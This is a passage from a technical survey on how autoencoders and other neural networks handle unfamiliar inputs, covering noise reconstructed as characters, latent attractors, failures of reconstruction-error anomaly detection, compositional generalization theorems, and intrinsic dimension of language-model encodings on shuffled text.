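Each aⱼ is a fixed pattern of 784 pixels, b is a fixed background image, and the hⱼ are nonnegative numbers that the earlier decoder layers compute from the encoding. Every output is therefore a mixture of the same 128 patterns, which training shaped to draw digits. The encoding has at most 19 numbers, so the decoder's possible outputs form a surface of at most 19 dimensions in the 784-dimensional space of images.

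Most noise images are far from any such surface. A flat surface with 19 dimensions captures on average only 19/784 = 2.4% of the random variation between noise images. Training also doesn't push the decoder towards flat grey, the best simple guess. A typical uniform noise image is about 15.7 away from a typical digit, almost twice its distance from grey and almost as far as it is from a completely black image.

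However, decoders can reconstruct some kinds of images they weren't trained on. Wertheimer, Poursaeed and Hariharan (2020), in *Augmentation-Interpolative AutoEncoders for Unsupervised Few-Shot Image Generation*, trained an autoencoder with 32-number encodings on MNIST digits and tested it on handwritten letters. The error per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255, was 13.5 for letters and 2.7 for digits, but the letters were still easy to recognize. The autoencoder reconstructed white noise poorly.

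Wertheimer and colleagues also varied how coarse the noise was, by drawing it at a low resolution and enlarging it. The error was lowest at an intermediate coarseness, which they suggest reflects the usual thickness of a pen stroke, but letters were still reconstructed more accurately than noise of any coarseness. Networks trained on photographs reconstructed noise better, but replaced the finest grain with faint, coarser patterns. A network trained on faces added fine ripples, which they attribute to the hair in its training images. The decoders had learned strokes and textures, and static lacks the strokes that letters share with digits.

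### Random pixels come back as characters

Agarwala and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each encoding size from 2 to 19, with two random seeds, for 300 passes through the data. They left out weight decay and other regularization to keep the geometry easy to interpret. They then gave each network 70,000 images from each of ten random sources. In five sources, each pixel was black or white, with a probability of 0.13, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.87 of being white. Three used beta distributions with means of about 0.14, 0.5 and 0.86. The last two used a uniform and a truncated normal distribution, both with a mean of 0.5. MNIST digits have a mean brightness of 0.13, so the darkest sources matched the digits in brightness but not in how the pixels were arranged.

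At the smallest encoding sizes, the autoencoder reconstructed noise as recognizable digits, and a single noise source could produce several different digits. At intermediate sizes, the output no longer differed between sources but still looked like a digit. At larger sizes (by 12 numbers for one of the seeds), the output became the invented character described earlier, which the paper calls a *generalized character*. Both the digits and the generalized characters changed with the seed and the encoding size.

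An autoencoder's default output is roughly the average training image, which is a blurred smudge. If the noise had only pushed the networks towards this default, they should have produced that smudge rather than characters. Agarwala and colleagues suggest that a network with a very short encoding has too few degrees of freedom to produce anything but a digit, while a longer encoding lets it produce something new. The last-layer formula is consistent with this, since a longer encoding allows more combinations of the 128 patterns. Training covered only the combinations that occur for digits. Other combinations still produce strokes, but the strokes need not form a digit.

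### How the map behaves around a noise image

The pictures alone do not reveal whether a noise image that comes back as a 7 also has the encoding of a 7. To investigate this, Agarwala and colleagues studied how the output changes when the input changes slightly. For a small change δ,

D(E(x + δ)) ≈ D(E(x)) + J(x) · δ

where J(x), the Jacobian, is a 784 by 784 matrix of derivatives. An eigenvector of J is a change that comes out in the same direction, multiplied by a number λ, its eigenvalue. A change with λ = 1 passes through intact, one with λ = 0.5 comes out half as large, and one with λ = 0 disappears. Complex eigenvalues indicate rotation. At most d eigenvalues can differ from zero if the encoding has d numbers. For an ideal autoencoder at a digit, changes that lead to other plausible digits would have λ = 1 and all other changes would have λ = 0.

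Running the two halves in the opposite order, by decoding an encoding z and then encoding the result, gives a much smaller matrix, K(z), with d rows and d columns. If the autoencoder reproduces x exactly, J(x) and K(E(x)) have the same non-zero eigenvalues. J is the product BA, where B is the decoder's derivative and A is the encoder's. If BAw = λw, multiplying both sides by A gives AB(Aw) = λ(Aw), so Aw is an eigenvector of AB with the same eigenvalue. For AB to equal K, the encoder's derivative must be the same at the original image and at its reconstruction, which exact reconstruction guarantees. The two sets of eigenvalues were close for digits but not for noise.

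On digits, the average eigenvalue was near 1 and fell slowly as the encoding grew. Few eigenvalues were near zero, even when the encoding had more dimensions than the data should need. The paper interprets this to mean that the networks used the spare dimensions to fit the digits more closely, and so learned a surface that is too large and includes images that aren't digits.

On noise, the averages varied erratically from one encoding size to the next, and the eigenvalues within a network were more spread out. The product of the d largest eigenvalues is negative when the map flips its surroundings like a mirror. It was almost never negative at digits, but in networks with longer encodings it was negative at about half of the noise images from all but the darkest sources. One would expect the same proportion from a random matrix, which fits a region where training did not constrain the map.

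Agarwala and colleagues conclude that an autoencoder can reconstruct noise as a digit even when the noise's encoding is far from that of any digit. They argue that nearby encodings must have similar matrices K, and they found that the average eigenvalues of K often differed between noise and digits. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the encodings. Their bound on the eigenvalues holds for symmetric matrices but not for all matrices, and in a ReLU network K can change abruptly between neighbouring points where a unit switches on. The conclusion is still plausible, because multiplying an encoding by 2 or 3 changes the decoded image little, so a distant encoding can decode to an ordinary-looking digit. Apart from the effect of the biases, ReLU layers scale their outputs by the same factor, and in the last layer tanh caps the bright strokes while black pixels stay black.

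The average eigenvalues clustered by the mean brightness of the noise. In networks with longer encodings, the average eigenvalue of J was highest for the three darkest sources, lower for the four with a mean of 0.5 and lowest for the three brightest. A unit in the first layer, with weights w₁, …, w₇₈₄, receives the sum Σ wᵢxᵢ. For independent pixels with mean m and standard deviation s, this sum has a mean of m · Σ wᵢ and a standard deviation of s · √(Σ wᵢ²). If the weights have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the sum is 3.9 ± 0.4 for uniform noise, 1.0 ± 0.5 for black-and-white noise with 13% white pixels, and 6.8 ± 0.5 with 87% white pixels. Even a small nonzero mean in the weights makes the sum depend more on the source's brightness than on the arrangement of pixels in any one image.

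Mean brightness accounts for three quarters of the squared length of uniform noise. For the black-and-white sources, its share ranges from 13% in the darkest to 87% in the brightest. The averages of all ten sources lie on the same line, from black through grey to white, which probably explains why a single network drew roughly the same character for all of them.

Projection onto a sphere might also explain the order of the clusters. Agarwala and colleagues point out that it magnifies small changes around points inside the sphere and shrinks them around points far outside. The darkest black-and-white images have a length of about 10.1 and the brightest about 26.1. If the network pulls both onto the same surface, it would shrink changes around the bright ones about 2.6 times as much.

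### Encoding and decoding repeatedly

The matrix K also describes what happens when a network repeatedly processes its own output. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (Fumero, Moschella et al., 2025) studies the map f(z) = E(D(z)), which decodes an encoding and encodes the result. At each point z, the difference f(z) − z is an arrow showing where the next pass will move the encoding. These arrows form a *latent vector field*, which any trained autoencoder has without further training.

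Whether the arrows lead anywhere depends on whether f brings points closer together. The map is contractive in a region if there is a constant C below 1 such that

‖f(z) − f(z′)‖ ≤ C · ‖z − z′‖

for every pair of points there. If f also maps the region into itself, repeated passes converge to one fixed point z\*, where f(z\*) = z\*. A fixed point is an attractor if all eigenvalues of K there are smaller than 1 in absolute value, and its *basin* is the set of starting points that end up at it. Near an attractor where passes shrink distances by a factor ρ, reducing the remaining distance a thousandfold takes about log(0.001)/log(ρ) passes. That is 10 passes for ρ = 0.5 and 66 for ρ = 0.9. In a small MNIST network, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the number of passes actually needed, and they were worse for distant starting points.

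Fumero and colleagues argue that ordinary training makes contraction common. Random starting weights already tend to shrink signals. In all 12 image architectures they tested before training, the outputs had lower variance than the Gaussian inputs. Weight decay keeps the weights small, which limits the network's derivatives. If training includes noisy or partly masked copies of each image, the network learns to map nearby inputs to the same output, which is contraction.

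However, for some weights, an autoencoder has no fixed point until training adjusts them (*Randomly initialized autoencoders*, 2026). Repeated passes can also settle into a cycle instead of a fixed point (*Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders*, 2026). The latter study followed an autoencoder trained on the Ising model, a simple model of magnetism, and found signs of a stable fixed point forming around the most strongly magnetized samples.

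Fumero and colleagues found that the attractors of networks with encodings of 2 to 16 numbers tended to be near copies of training images. Networks with longer encodings had lower errors on new images, and their attractors copied the training data less. An MNIST network with 128-number encodings began training with a single attractor and gained more as training went on. Attractors reached from Gaussian noise came to resemble those reached from digits.

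The same method can extract information from a network without any data. Fumero and colleagues drew 4,096 random encodings for the autoencoder inside Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and ran each to its attractor. They then used the attractors as a dictionary and approximated the encoding of a real image by a weighted sum of a few of them. For test images from six datasets, including satellite pictures and microscope images of tissue, this gave a lower error than using the same number of random perpendicular directions. This is a weak comparison, since almost any directions typical of real images should do better than random ones, but the attractors' image structure could only have come from the trained weights.

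That experiment started from random encodings, but an older one started from images of random pixels. *On denoising autoencoders trained to minimise binary cross-entropy* (2017) took autoencoders that had learned to remove noise from pictures of faces and applied them repeatedly to uniform random pixels. A few passes produced face-like images, because each pass of an ideal denoiser moves an image towards more probable ones. The faces came from the autoencoders' training rather than from the random pixels.

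Fumero and colleagues give a similar account for encodings. They prove that repeated passes move an encoding towards peaks in the density of the training encodings, but they assume that f contracts over a single convex region containing all the fixed points. Such a region can contain only one fixed point, so the theorem covers at most one basin at a time, not the many attractors that trained networks have.

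An attractor contains very little information about the noise image that led to it, because the end point depends only on which basin the starting image lies in. Even if 5,000 starting images led to 5,000 different attractors, knowing the attractor would provide only log₂ 5,000 ≈ 12 bits of information about the start, while a noise image of 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels contains 6,272 bits. The encoding after a single pass may retain more, but measuring that would require a separate test, such as a probe.

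The path to an attractor keeps more information than the end point because its early steps still depend on where it began. Fumero and colleagues found that paths from noise and from digits became easier to tell apart as training progressed, even when they ended at similar attractors. They used such paths to detect structured shifts in the inputs to a large image model trained on ImageNet photographs. They computed attractors from 2,000 training images and scored each test image by the average distance between its path and those attractors.

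A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also wrongly accepted between 26% and 30% of the images from four other collections of scenes, textures, and plants and animals. The comparison method, which used the average distance to 2,000 neighbours, accepted every scene image, but nearest-neighbour methods normally use far fewer neighbours. The test contained no images of random pixels.

### Why a good reconstruction is weak evidence of familiarity

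A fixed point of the full autoencoder is an image that it reproduces perfectly, whether or not that image resembles the training data. This is a problem for a popular kind of detector, which flags an input as unfamiliar when its reconstruction error is high. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) points out that nothing in training constrains the error on abnormal inputs, so a network trained only on normal images will not necessarily reconstruct abnormal ones badly, as is usually assumed.

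*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that autoencoders can reconstruct some anomalies with zero error. The proof starts with principal component analysis, which reconstructs x as VVᵀx, where the columns of V are the d perpendicular directions of greatest variation in the training data. It reconstructs any point a = Vc exactly, because VᵀV is the identity matrix and so VVᵀa = VVᵀVc = Vc = a. The vector c can be arbitrarily long, so a can be arbitrarily far from all the training data. The same holds for linear autoencoders at their optimum. A ReLU autoencoder behaves linearly beyond the edge of its data, so it can also reconstruct distant points exactly. For example, if the training points lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), a simple ReLU network that reconstructs them also reconstructs (1000, 1000).

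A realistic test used a convolutional autoencoder that encodes each image as two numbers, trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7. Points on a grid in the encoding space were decoded into images, which were then passed back through the network. One of these images resembled none of the three digits, yet its reconstruction error was 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed training digit. Regions that decode to such images did not appear for every seed or choice of digits, and some vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. A developer who has only normal data can't tell from the error on that data whether the network has such regions.

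Their image came from the decoder, which makes it a worst case, but autoencoders can also reconstruct ordinary out-of-distribution images well. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, trained an autoencoder on zeros alone and found images of other digits that it reconstructed better than at least 48% of the test zeros. For some digits, a larger bottleneck made other digits harder to detect. For a network trained on 2s, a threshold that accepted 95% of new 2s also accepted 47% of the other digits when the encoding had 4 numbers, and all of them when it had 16 or more. For a network trained on 1s, such a threshold accepted less than 1% of the other digits at every encoding size.

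Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, explain these failures geometrically. Suppose normal data lies on the x-axis and the y-axis. A linear network that reproduces both axes must reproduce the whole plane they span, including points such as (3, 3) that lie on neither. A non-linear network could avoid this, but minimizing reconstruction error on the axes doesn't require it to. When Yamaç and colleagues repeated the experiment with the digits 4, 5 and 7 and a longer encoding, a 1 had a small reconstruction error, presumably because it can be built from strokes of the other digits.

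They also tested whether reconstruction error could detect damaged photographs, using networks trained on clean ones. The table gives the probability that a damaged photograph has a higher error than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance. The variational autoencoder is also trained to make its encodings follow a fixed random distribution.

| Damage | Plain autoencoder | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
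| Added random noise | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Blur | 0.568 | 0.133 |
| Rain | 0.440 | 0.791 |
| Underwater effects | 0.295 | 0.449 |

Both networks detected added noise almost perfectly, which suggests that reconstruction error is a reasonable way to detect random pixels in particular. Blur was much harder to detect. At the strongest setting, the variational autoencoder's squared error was almost nine times lower on blurred pictures than on clean ones, because smooth pictures have little detail to lose. Yamaç and colleagues raised the average across all 16 test settings from 0.504 to 0.929 by also training the plain autoencoder to keep its output away from deliberately damaged inputs. Their guarantee covers only the kinds of damage sampled in training.

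Reconstruction error therefore depends on how complex an image is as well as how unfamiliar it is. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of out-of-distribution detectors for reinforcement learning, warns against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal. Generative models that compute an explicit likelihood for each input can make similar mistakes.

One remedy is to check the encoding as well as the reconstruction error. Denouden and colleagues combined the error with the distance between an input's encoding and the centre of the training encodings. For the network trained on 2s with 16-number encodings, this cut the share of other digits wrongly accepted from 100% to 26%. The combined score did worse in some other networks, and Bouman and Heskes warn that anomalies can share encodings with normal data.

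In the study by Yamaç and colleagues, each of the two checks missed a digit that the other detected. An 8 had a large reconstruction error, but its encoding was close to that of a 5 because the encoder had removed most of what made the 8 unusual. A 1 had a small reconstruction error, but a second autoencoder, trained on the encodings of normal digits, reconstructed the 1's encoding badly.

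## Conditions under which encodings stay meaningful on unfamiliar inputs

The autoencoder that Wertheimer and colleagues trained on digits could reconstruct handwritten letters but not static, because letters and digits share strokes. Other researchers have tried to specify more precisely what an unfamiliar input must share with the training data, and what properties the network must have, for the encoding to stay meaningful.

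### New combinations of familiar factors

Most of this work concerns inputs that combine familiar properties in new ways. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) gives a formal definition, in which each image comes from a few factors such as size, shape and colour. A small blue cube tests recombination if the training set contains no small blue cubes (P_train(small, cube, blue) = 0). The rules that turn factors into images and correct answers must be the same in training and testing.

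One approach is to use a *disentangled* encoding, which gives each factor its own number, so that changing an object's colour changes only the colour number. An *entangled* encoding mixes several factors in a single number.

Disentanglement is difficult on real data because factors often vary together. Tall people tend to have long feet, for example, and a network trained on photographs of people might encode both as one "size" number. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) trained 4,260 variational autoencoders on images with correlated factors and proved that, under smoothness assumptions, such models can match correlated data perfectly only if their encodings are entangled. This is because a variational autoencoder usually assumes that the numbers in its encoding are independent. If one number stood for height and another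 for foot length, the model would generate tall people with tiny feet far more often than they occur.

Träuble and colleagues trained models on images of an object in a simple room, where larger objects almost always appeared at larger viewing angles. The resulting encodings entangled size with angle. The pair scored 0.38 on a measure of how hard two factors are to separate, compared with 0.09 for a typical uncorrelated pair. One of these models still correctly reconstructed images that the training distribution ruled out, such as a large object at a small angle.

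A plot of the two entangled numbers suggests why. In the training data, lines of equal size and lines of equal angle formed a slanted grid, and the encodings of the new images fell where those lines would continue. For a simplified example, suppose the two numbers are size + angle and size − angle, and both factors range from 0 to 1. In training, size and angle are nearly equal, so the second number stays close to 0. A new image with size 0.9 and angle 0.1 gets the encoding (1.0, 0.8). Half the sum of these numbers still gives the right size, and half their difference gives the right angle, so both factors can be recovered even though the encoding is entangled.

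Training doesn't force the grid to continue this way, and the evidence that it does is mostly visual. The model in the main example also had the best disentanglement score of the 180 models, so it may not be typical. Entanglement is fairly easy to undo, though. With 100 labelled images, a linear correction lowered the entanglement score for size and angle from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often gave perfect disentanglement despite the correlation.

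### Colours the encoder saw and colours it did not

Networks handle a new combination of familiar values more easily than a new value, such as a colour missing from the training set. Dittadi tested new values with simulated camera images of a robot finger and a cube. The images varied in seven factors: three joint angles and the cube's two position coordinates, rotation and colour. The million images covered less than 0.1% of the 1.5 billion possible combinations, so almost any further image was a new combination even before Dittadi introduced new colours.

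The 1,080 encoders were trained on images of cubes in eight of twelve colours. Small predictor networks then learned to read the factors from the encodings, using images in only some of those eight colours. Some test colours were therefore new only to the predictors, while the four colours left out of encoder training were new to both networks.

When the colours were new only to the predictor, predictors that used fully disentangled encodings reliably had very low errors, while errors with other encodings varied widely. This is probably because a predictor of the cube's position can learn to ignore colour when a separate number encodes it, so a new colour doesn't change its answer.

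When the colours were new to the encoder as well, disentanglement didn't predict performance. The encoder often got the cube's rotation wrong, even though the change didn't involve rotation, and the decoder drew the cube in one of the training colours. The separation between factors therefore held only for the colours in the encoder's training set. Adding noise to the training images made the encoders much more robust to new colours.

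Dittadi also tested whether these benefits carried over to robot control, training 11,520 policies to reach or push the cube with a subset of the same encoders. Disentanglement made a negligible difference to the policies, even for colours the encoder had seen. Accuracy on the simple prediction task was a better guide to how the policies would perform, because encoders that predicted factors well under a shift tended to give policies that worked under similar shifts, including the move to a real robot.

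Other encoders in the thesis divided a scene into *slots*, one vector per object. When one object had unfamiliar properties, predictors still predicted the other objects' properties about as well as before. They did worse on the unfamiliar object, and retraining them on the shifted images hardly helped, which suggests that the problem was in the encoding. Changes to the whole scene did more damage. Cropping and enlarging the images often disrupted the separation into objects, and predictions of most properties became much worse.

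### When the mathematics guarantees recombination

A guarantee needs an assumption about how factors combine. In the simplest one, the encoding is a sum of a shape vector and a colour vector. Suppose that training contains three of the four combinations of two shapes and two colours:

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | (3, 1) | (4, 3) |
| Square | (1, 2) | not in training |

Changing a circle from red to blue adds (1, 2) to its encoding. If each encoding is the sum of a shape vector and a color vector, the same change must add (1, 2) to the red square's encoding, which is (1, 2), so the blue square's encoding is (2, 4). Without that assumption, the three known encodings don't constrain the fourth.

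*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) proves an extension of this result to n shapes and n colours. If each encoding is the sum of a shape vector and a colour vector, and these vectors point in enough independent directions, a linear classifier can learn to classify every combination correctly from a training set in which each shape and each colour appears in only two combinations. With ten shapes and ten colours, that is 20 of the 100 combinations.

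The training combinations also have to link all the shapes and colours into one connected group. Suppose the first five shapes appear only with the first five colours, and the other five shapes only with the other five colours. Adding a nonzero vector to the first five shape vectors and subtracting it from the first five colour vectors would leave every training encoding unchanged. It would change the encodings that pair a shape from one group with a colour from the other, so the training data doesn't determine them.

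This result starts from encodings that already have the right form. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, prove when an autoencoder finds such a form without labels. Their decoder is additive. It splits the encoding into blocks, draws a separate image from each block and adds the images together:

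D(z) = D₁(z₁) + D₂(z₂) + …

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Every image comes from exactly one setting of the true factors, through a smooth map.
- The true map is a sum over blocks of factors, and the decoder's blocks divide the encoding in the same way.
- Each block's image reveals the value of that block.
- The true map is sufficiently curved. If it were linear, an encoding that mixed the factors would reconstruct the images equally well.
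- The factor values in the training data fill a connected region.
- The encoding has as many numbers as there are true factors, and the autoencoder reconstructs the training distribution with no error at all.

Under these assumptions, each block of the encoding depends on only one block of true factors. The decoder generates the correct image for every combination of block values, as long as each value occurred somewhere in training.

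The second conclusion follows from the first. The learned sum equals the true sum on the training data, so each learned part must match its true counterpart up to a constant, and the constants cancel. Since D₁ depends only on z₁, training fixes its output for every value of z₁ in the training data, regardless of z₂. The same holds for D₂, so the sum is also right for new pairs of these values.

Applying the theorem to shape and colour takes two adjustments. First, the theorem excludes factors with a few separate values, so the shape would have to vary smoothly from circle to square, and the colour from red to blue. Training could then leave out images where the shape is nearly square and the colour nearly blue. Second, colour multiplies a shape's brightness instead of adding to it. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that a known, reversible transformation of the image can fix this. A logarithm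 turns products into sums, but it is undefined for a completely black pixel.

One test of the theorem used images of two balls that moved up and down, with every image that had both balls in the upper half left out of training. An additive decoder and an ordinary decoder both reconstructed the training images well, but only the additive decoder could draw both balls in the upper half. On the unseen images, the match between encodings and true ball heights was about 90 out of 100 for the additive model and 74 for the ordinary one, with an uncertainty of about 5 points for each.

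The guarantee covers only the decoder. Training constrains the encoder only on training images, so the theorem ensures that an unseen combination has a correct encoding, but not that the encoder will produce it. One could still find that encoding by searching for the one whose decoded image matches the input. Lachapelle and colleagues also stress that disentanglement alone isn't enough for the guarantee, because two decoders can agree on every training combination and disagree elsewhere unless something restricts their form.

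Additive decoders cannot represent one object hiding another. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, allow for such overlap but assume that the model receives the true factors and knows the rule for combining the parts. In their experiments, the network generated images of two small figures from their positions, shapes, sizes and colours. During training, one figure stayed close to a fixed setting while the other varied.

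An ordinary network had an R² of 0.95 on familiar combinations and −0.50 across all combinations. A network of about the same size that drew each figure separately and then overlaid them scored 0.96 and 0.95. Leaving a range of positions out of training caused errors exactly in that range. When the two figures were always so close together in training that part of the rear one never showed, R² across all combinations fell to 0.59. A version with transparency scored 0.98, better than the original, even though it broke one of the theorem's conditions, so the conditions are sufficient for recombination but not necessary.

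Later work extends these results to more complicated processes. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) considers images built in stages from a set of concepts. Its theorem covers a new combination of concepts if, at every stage, all the inputs that could arise also arise under some training combination. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the steps language models take to solve problems, and assumes that each hidden choice leaves its own observable cue. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) found that image generators recombined factors less well after training with coarse or incomplete information about those factors. It tentatively links this result to the theorem of Wiedemer and colleagues, suggesting that such information may break up the region that training covers.

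### Discarding the right information

In all these theorems, each new input combines parts that appeared in training. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) gives a general condition for finite sets of inputs, with a computer-checked proof. A network provably generalizes to new combinations if its parts correspond to the steps of the true computation and each part's output preserves exactly the distinctions that the true computation makes at that step.

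Li's example uses three binary inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The first step sets z to 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and to 0 otherwise. The second step compares z with x₃ in the same way. Training omits two of the eight possible inputs, 100 and 110, so whenever x₁ is 1 in training, x₃ is also 1.

One part of the network turns x₁ and x₂ into an encoding h, and another turns h and x₃ into the answer. If h has different values for the pairs 10 and 01, the second part receives the value for 10 only with x₃ = 1 during training, so the input 100 gives it a combination it has never received. If h has the same value for both pairs, the second part receives the same input for 100 as for 010, which was in the training set.

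To encourage this merging, Li added random noise to h and penalized large values. Over 25 runs, the network got every unseen input right. Dropping any one of the three requirements reduced accuracy on unseen inputs to 0%, although accuracy on the training inputs stayed perfect. This merging is a form of feature collapse, but it makes the encoding more useful here because the merged inputs are equivalent for the rest of the computation.

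Li also proves the converse, that only networks meeting these requirements provably recombine. For this proof, Li assumes that a guarantee requires every part to have been trained on the inputs it receives at test time. Li acknowledges that a network that doesn't meet the requirements might still succeed, since it could in principle start with the right weights by luck.

### Does the network's form have to match the rule?

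Rocha and colleagues propose that a network generalizes to an input outside its training data *only if* it uses a representation that is structurally equivalent to the process behind the data. The parts of the representation, and the ways they combine, must correspond to those of the process for every admissible input. Computer arithmetic that squares a number meets this condition, apart from rounding, but a ReLU network fitted to x² does not, however small its error on the training data.

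The claim applies to each computed quantity separately, because a quantity is subject to the limits of every fitted component used to compute it. Rocha and colleagues illustrate this with the function 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin. They gave one group of networks the exact value of r, so rotating the input couldn't affect the output. These networks had an error of 0.049 on familiar inputs and 0.046 at new angles. At new distances, where the output depended on the fitted part, their error rose to 4.88, worse than the 2.42 of ordinary networks.

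The same reasoning applies to rules about objects or words. A network that learns a separate vector for each person it meets can't apply a rule about grandparents to someone new, because the new person's vector contains no information. Rocha and colleagues contrast this with ESBN, which stores the vectors in a separate memory and learns its rules over abstract labels. ESBN applied rules such as "same or different" almost perfectly to new items. Copying also doesn't depend on which items are involved, and language models can copy even random tokens.

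The main experiment used the function sin(x² + y²). The training set had 1,200 points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin, and the test points lay at distances of 2.2 to 4. A computer search over formulas built from a fixed set of operations recovered the function exactly. Six ReLU networks trained on the same points had an average error of more than 4 at the new distances, although the true function stays between −1 and 1. When the researchers removed sine from the available operations, the search returned a wrong formula, so its success depended on someone supplying the right operations.

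Rocha and colleagues then calculated how many test points had values already determined by the training data. The function repeats whenever u = x² + y² increases by 2π ≈ 6.28. Training covers u from 1 to 4.84, and the test points cover u from 4.84 to 16, a length of 11.16. Within the test range, the training data therefore determine the function from 7.28 to 11.12 and from 13.57 to 16. These two ranges have a combined length of 3.84 + 2.43 = 6.27, which is 56.2% of the test range. Counting the actual test points gave 56.3%.

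The 56.3% is the share of test points whose answers the training data determines once one knows that the function repeats. It is not an accuracy or a limit on what the formula can answer. The share depends on which properties of the function are known. If one also uses the sine function's symmetry, sin(π − u) = sin(u), the training data determines the answers for all the test points. The result does show that a point far from the training data can have a known answer, since the points in the 56.3% were on average farther from that data than the rest, at 1.16 against 0.82.

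Whether the criterion is necessary depends on what counts as generalizing. Exactness isn't necessary for giving useful answers on new inputs. Wiedemer and colleagues' network learned only approximate versions of its two parts and still had an R² of 0.95 across unseen combinations. Rocha and colleagues themselves describe GraIL, which predicts relations in entirely new networks of entities by approximate scoring. They also note that a network whose output levels off will stay close to a function that levels off, even if it has learned nothing about that region. The case for requiring exactness is even weaker for a single input, because a fitted curve is right wherever it happens to cross the true one outside the training range.

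If generalizing means agreeing exactly with the true process everywhere, the claim is much harder to refute, but it becomes close to a definition. Rocha and colleagues say that a fitted network would refute it by agreeing exactly, even on inputs chosen to make it fail, with a process it cannot represent exactly. It is hard to see how any network could do that. They also say they have not proved that the criterion is necessary. It is better supported as a sufficient condition, because a computation that matches the true process at every step, including the encoding of the input, will be right on any input the process covers.

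### Why random pixels meet none of these conditions

The recombination results cover images produced by some setting of the true factors, such as slant and stroke thickness for digits. Like a decoder's outputs, these images form a thin surface in pixel space, and an image of independent random pixels practically never lands on it. Random pixels therefore have no correct encoding, whereas an unseen combination of factors has one, even if an encoder trained on digits might fail to find it.

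The theorem of Lachapelle and colleagues doesn't cover the case where we instead treat every pixel as a factor, which would make static a new combination of familiar brightness values. Some margin pixels are black in every training image, so they have only one familiar value, and the digits come nowhere near filling a 784-dimensional region. The curvature assumption also requires at least two output numbers for every single-number factor, so 784 factors would need 1,568 numbers, but the image has only 784.

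Li's approach is to check whether each part of a network received its current input during training. Suppose the first part of a network trained on MNIST processes patches of 3 by 3 pixels. The 60,000 training images contain about 41 million such patches, many of them entirely black. Even with brightness rounded to eight levels, there are 8⁹ ≈ 134 million possible patches, so most patches of random pixels will not have appeared in training.

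No rule assigns a digit to static, so a digit classifier has no rule to match there. Other rules, such as average brightness, do apply to static, and a single linear layer has the right form to compute average brightness. But a layer trained to do this on MNIST would still get the brightness of static wrong. The margins of the digit images are always black, so training can't determine the right weights for those pixels.

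## Language models given shuffled or random text

Unlike random pixels, random text meets some of the conditions above. A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often about 100,000 entries, and learns a vector for each entry during training. A string of random tokens is therefore a new arrangement of parts the model has already learned, whereas most small patches of a random image are unlike the patches in training images.

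### Kinds of apparent nonsense

Shuffled text is real text with its tokens in random order. "The dog chased the ball into the river" might become "river the into dog the ball the chased". The words keep their usual frequencies, but the grammar and most of the meaning are gone. Uniformly random tokens lose the frequencies too, because a rare word fragment is as likely to appear as "the". This difference matters when researchers test whether separate models respond similarly to such text.

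Experiments with "random tokens" often use something between natural text and tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, pick a document at random and shuffle its tokens, because some vocabulary entries are so rare in training that the model has barely learned them. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) leaves out the 4% most common and least common tokens.

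Other text only looks random to a human reader. *À la recherche du sens perdu* (Erziev, 2025) found that many leading models could follow a simple English instruction written in unreadable symbols, such as Byzantine musical notation. The text wasn't random, because the letters could be recovered from the symbols. Number sequences that a model writes can likewise carry traces of that model.

### Estimating the dimension of a cloud of encodings

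In the language models discussed here, each layer updates a token's encoding using that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's encoding can depend on the whole text, so researchers often use it to represent the text. The encodings of 10,000 texts form a cloud of 10,000 points. The cloud's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions needed to describe it locally. A curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, even if it winds through thousands of dimensions.

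The common estimator TwoNN uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If points are spread at random with an even local density in d dimensions, the number expected within a distance r grows as r^d. It follows that

P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ^(−d)

Half the ratios exceed 2 when d = 1, but when d = 10 half of them exceed only 1.07. The logarithm of the ratio averages 1/d, so N points give the estimate

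d ≈ N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

Dimension estimates from very small neighbourhoods can mostly reflect noise, and the curvature of the point cloud can distort estimates from large ones. GRIDE, a generalization of the TwoNN estimator, compares the distances to the k-th and 2k-th neighbours. In d dimensions, a ball needs a radius about 2^(1/d) times as large to hold twice as many points, so if the 64th neighbour is 1.07 times as far away as the 32nd, d is about 10. Researchers vary k and look for a range where the estimate is stable.

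### A peak that shuffled text lacks

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) applies GRIDE to versions of OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral with about 7 billion parameters. All five models have 32 layers and encode each token as 4,096 numbers. The paper uses 20-token sequences from novels, encyclopedia articles and mixed web text, and takes the last token's encoding at every layer.

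The intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten. On real text it rose to a peak in the early to middle layers, starting around layer 6 or 7 and mostly ending by layer 20. In OPT the peak came later, at about layers 17 to 23. Shuffling each whole text collection before cutting it into sequences removed the peak, and the dimension stayed low in every layer. Untrained models had no peak even on real text, and the peak grew across versions of Pythia saved during training. The peak therefore depends on both training and some structure in the text.

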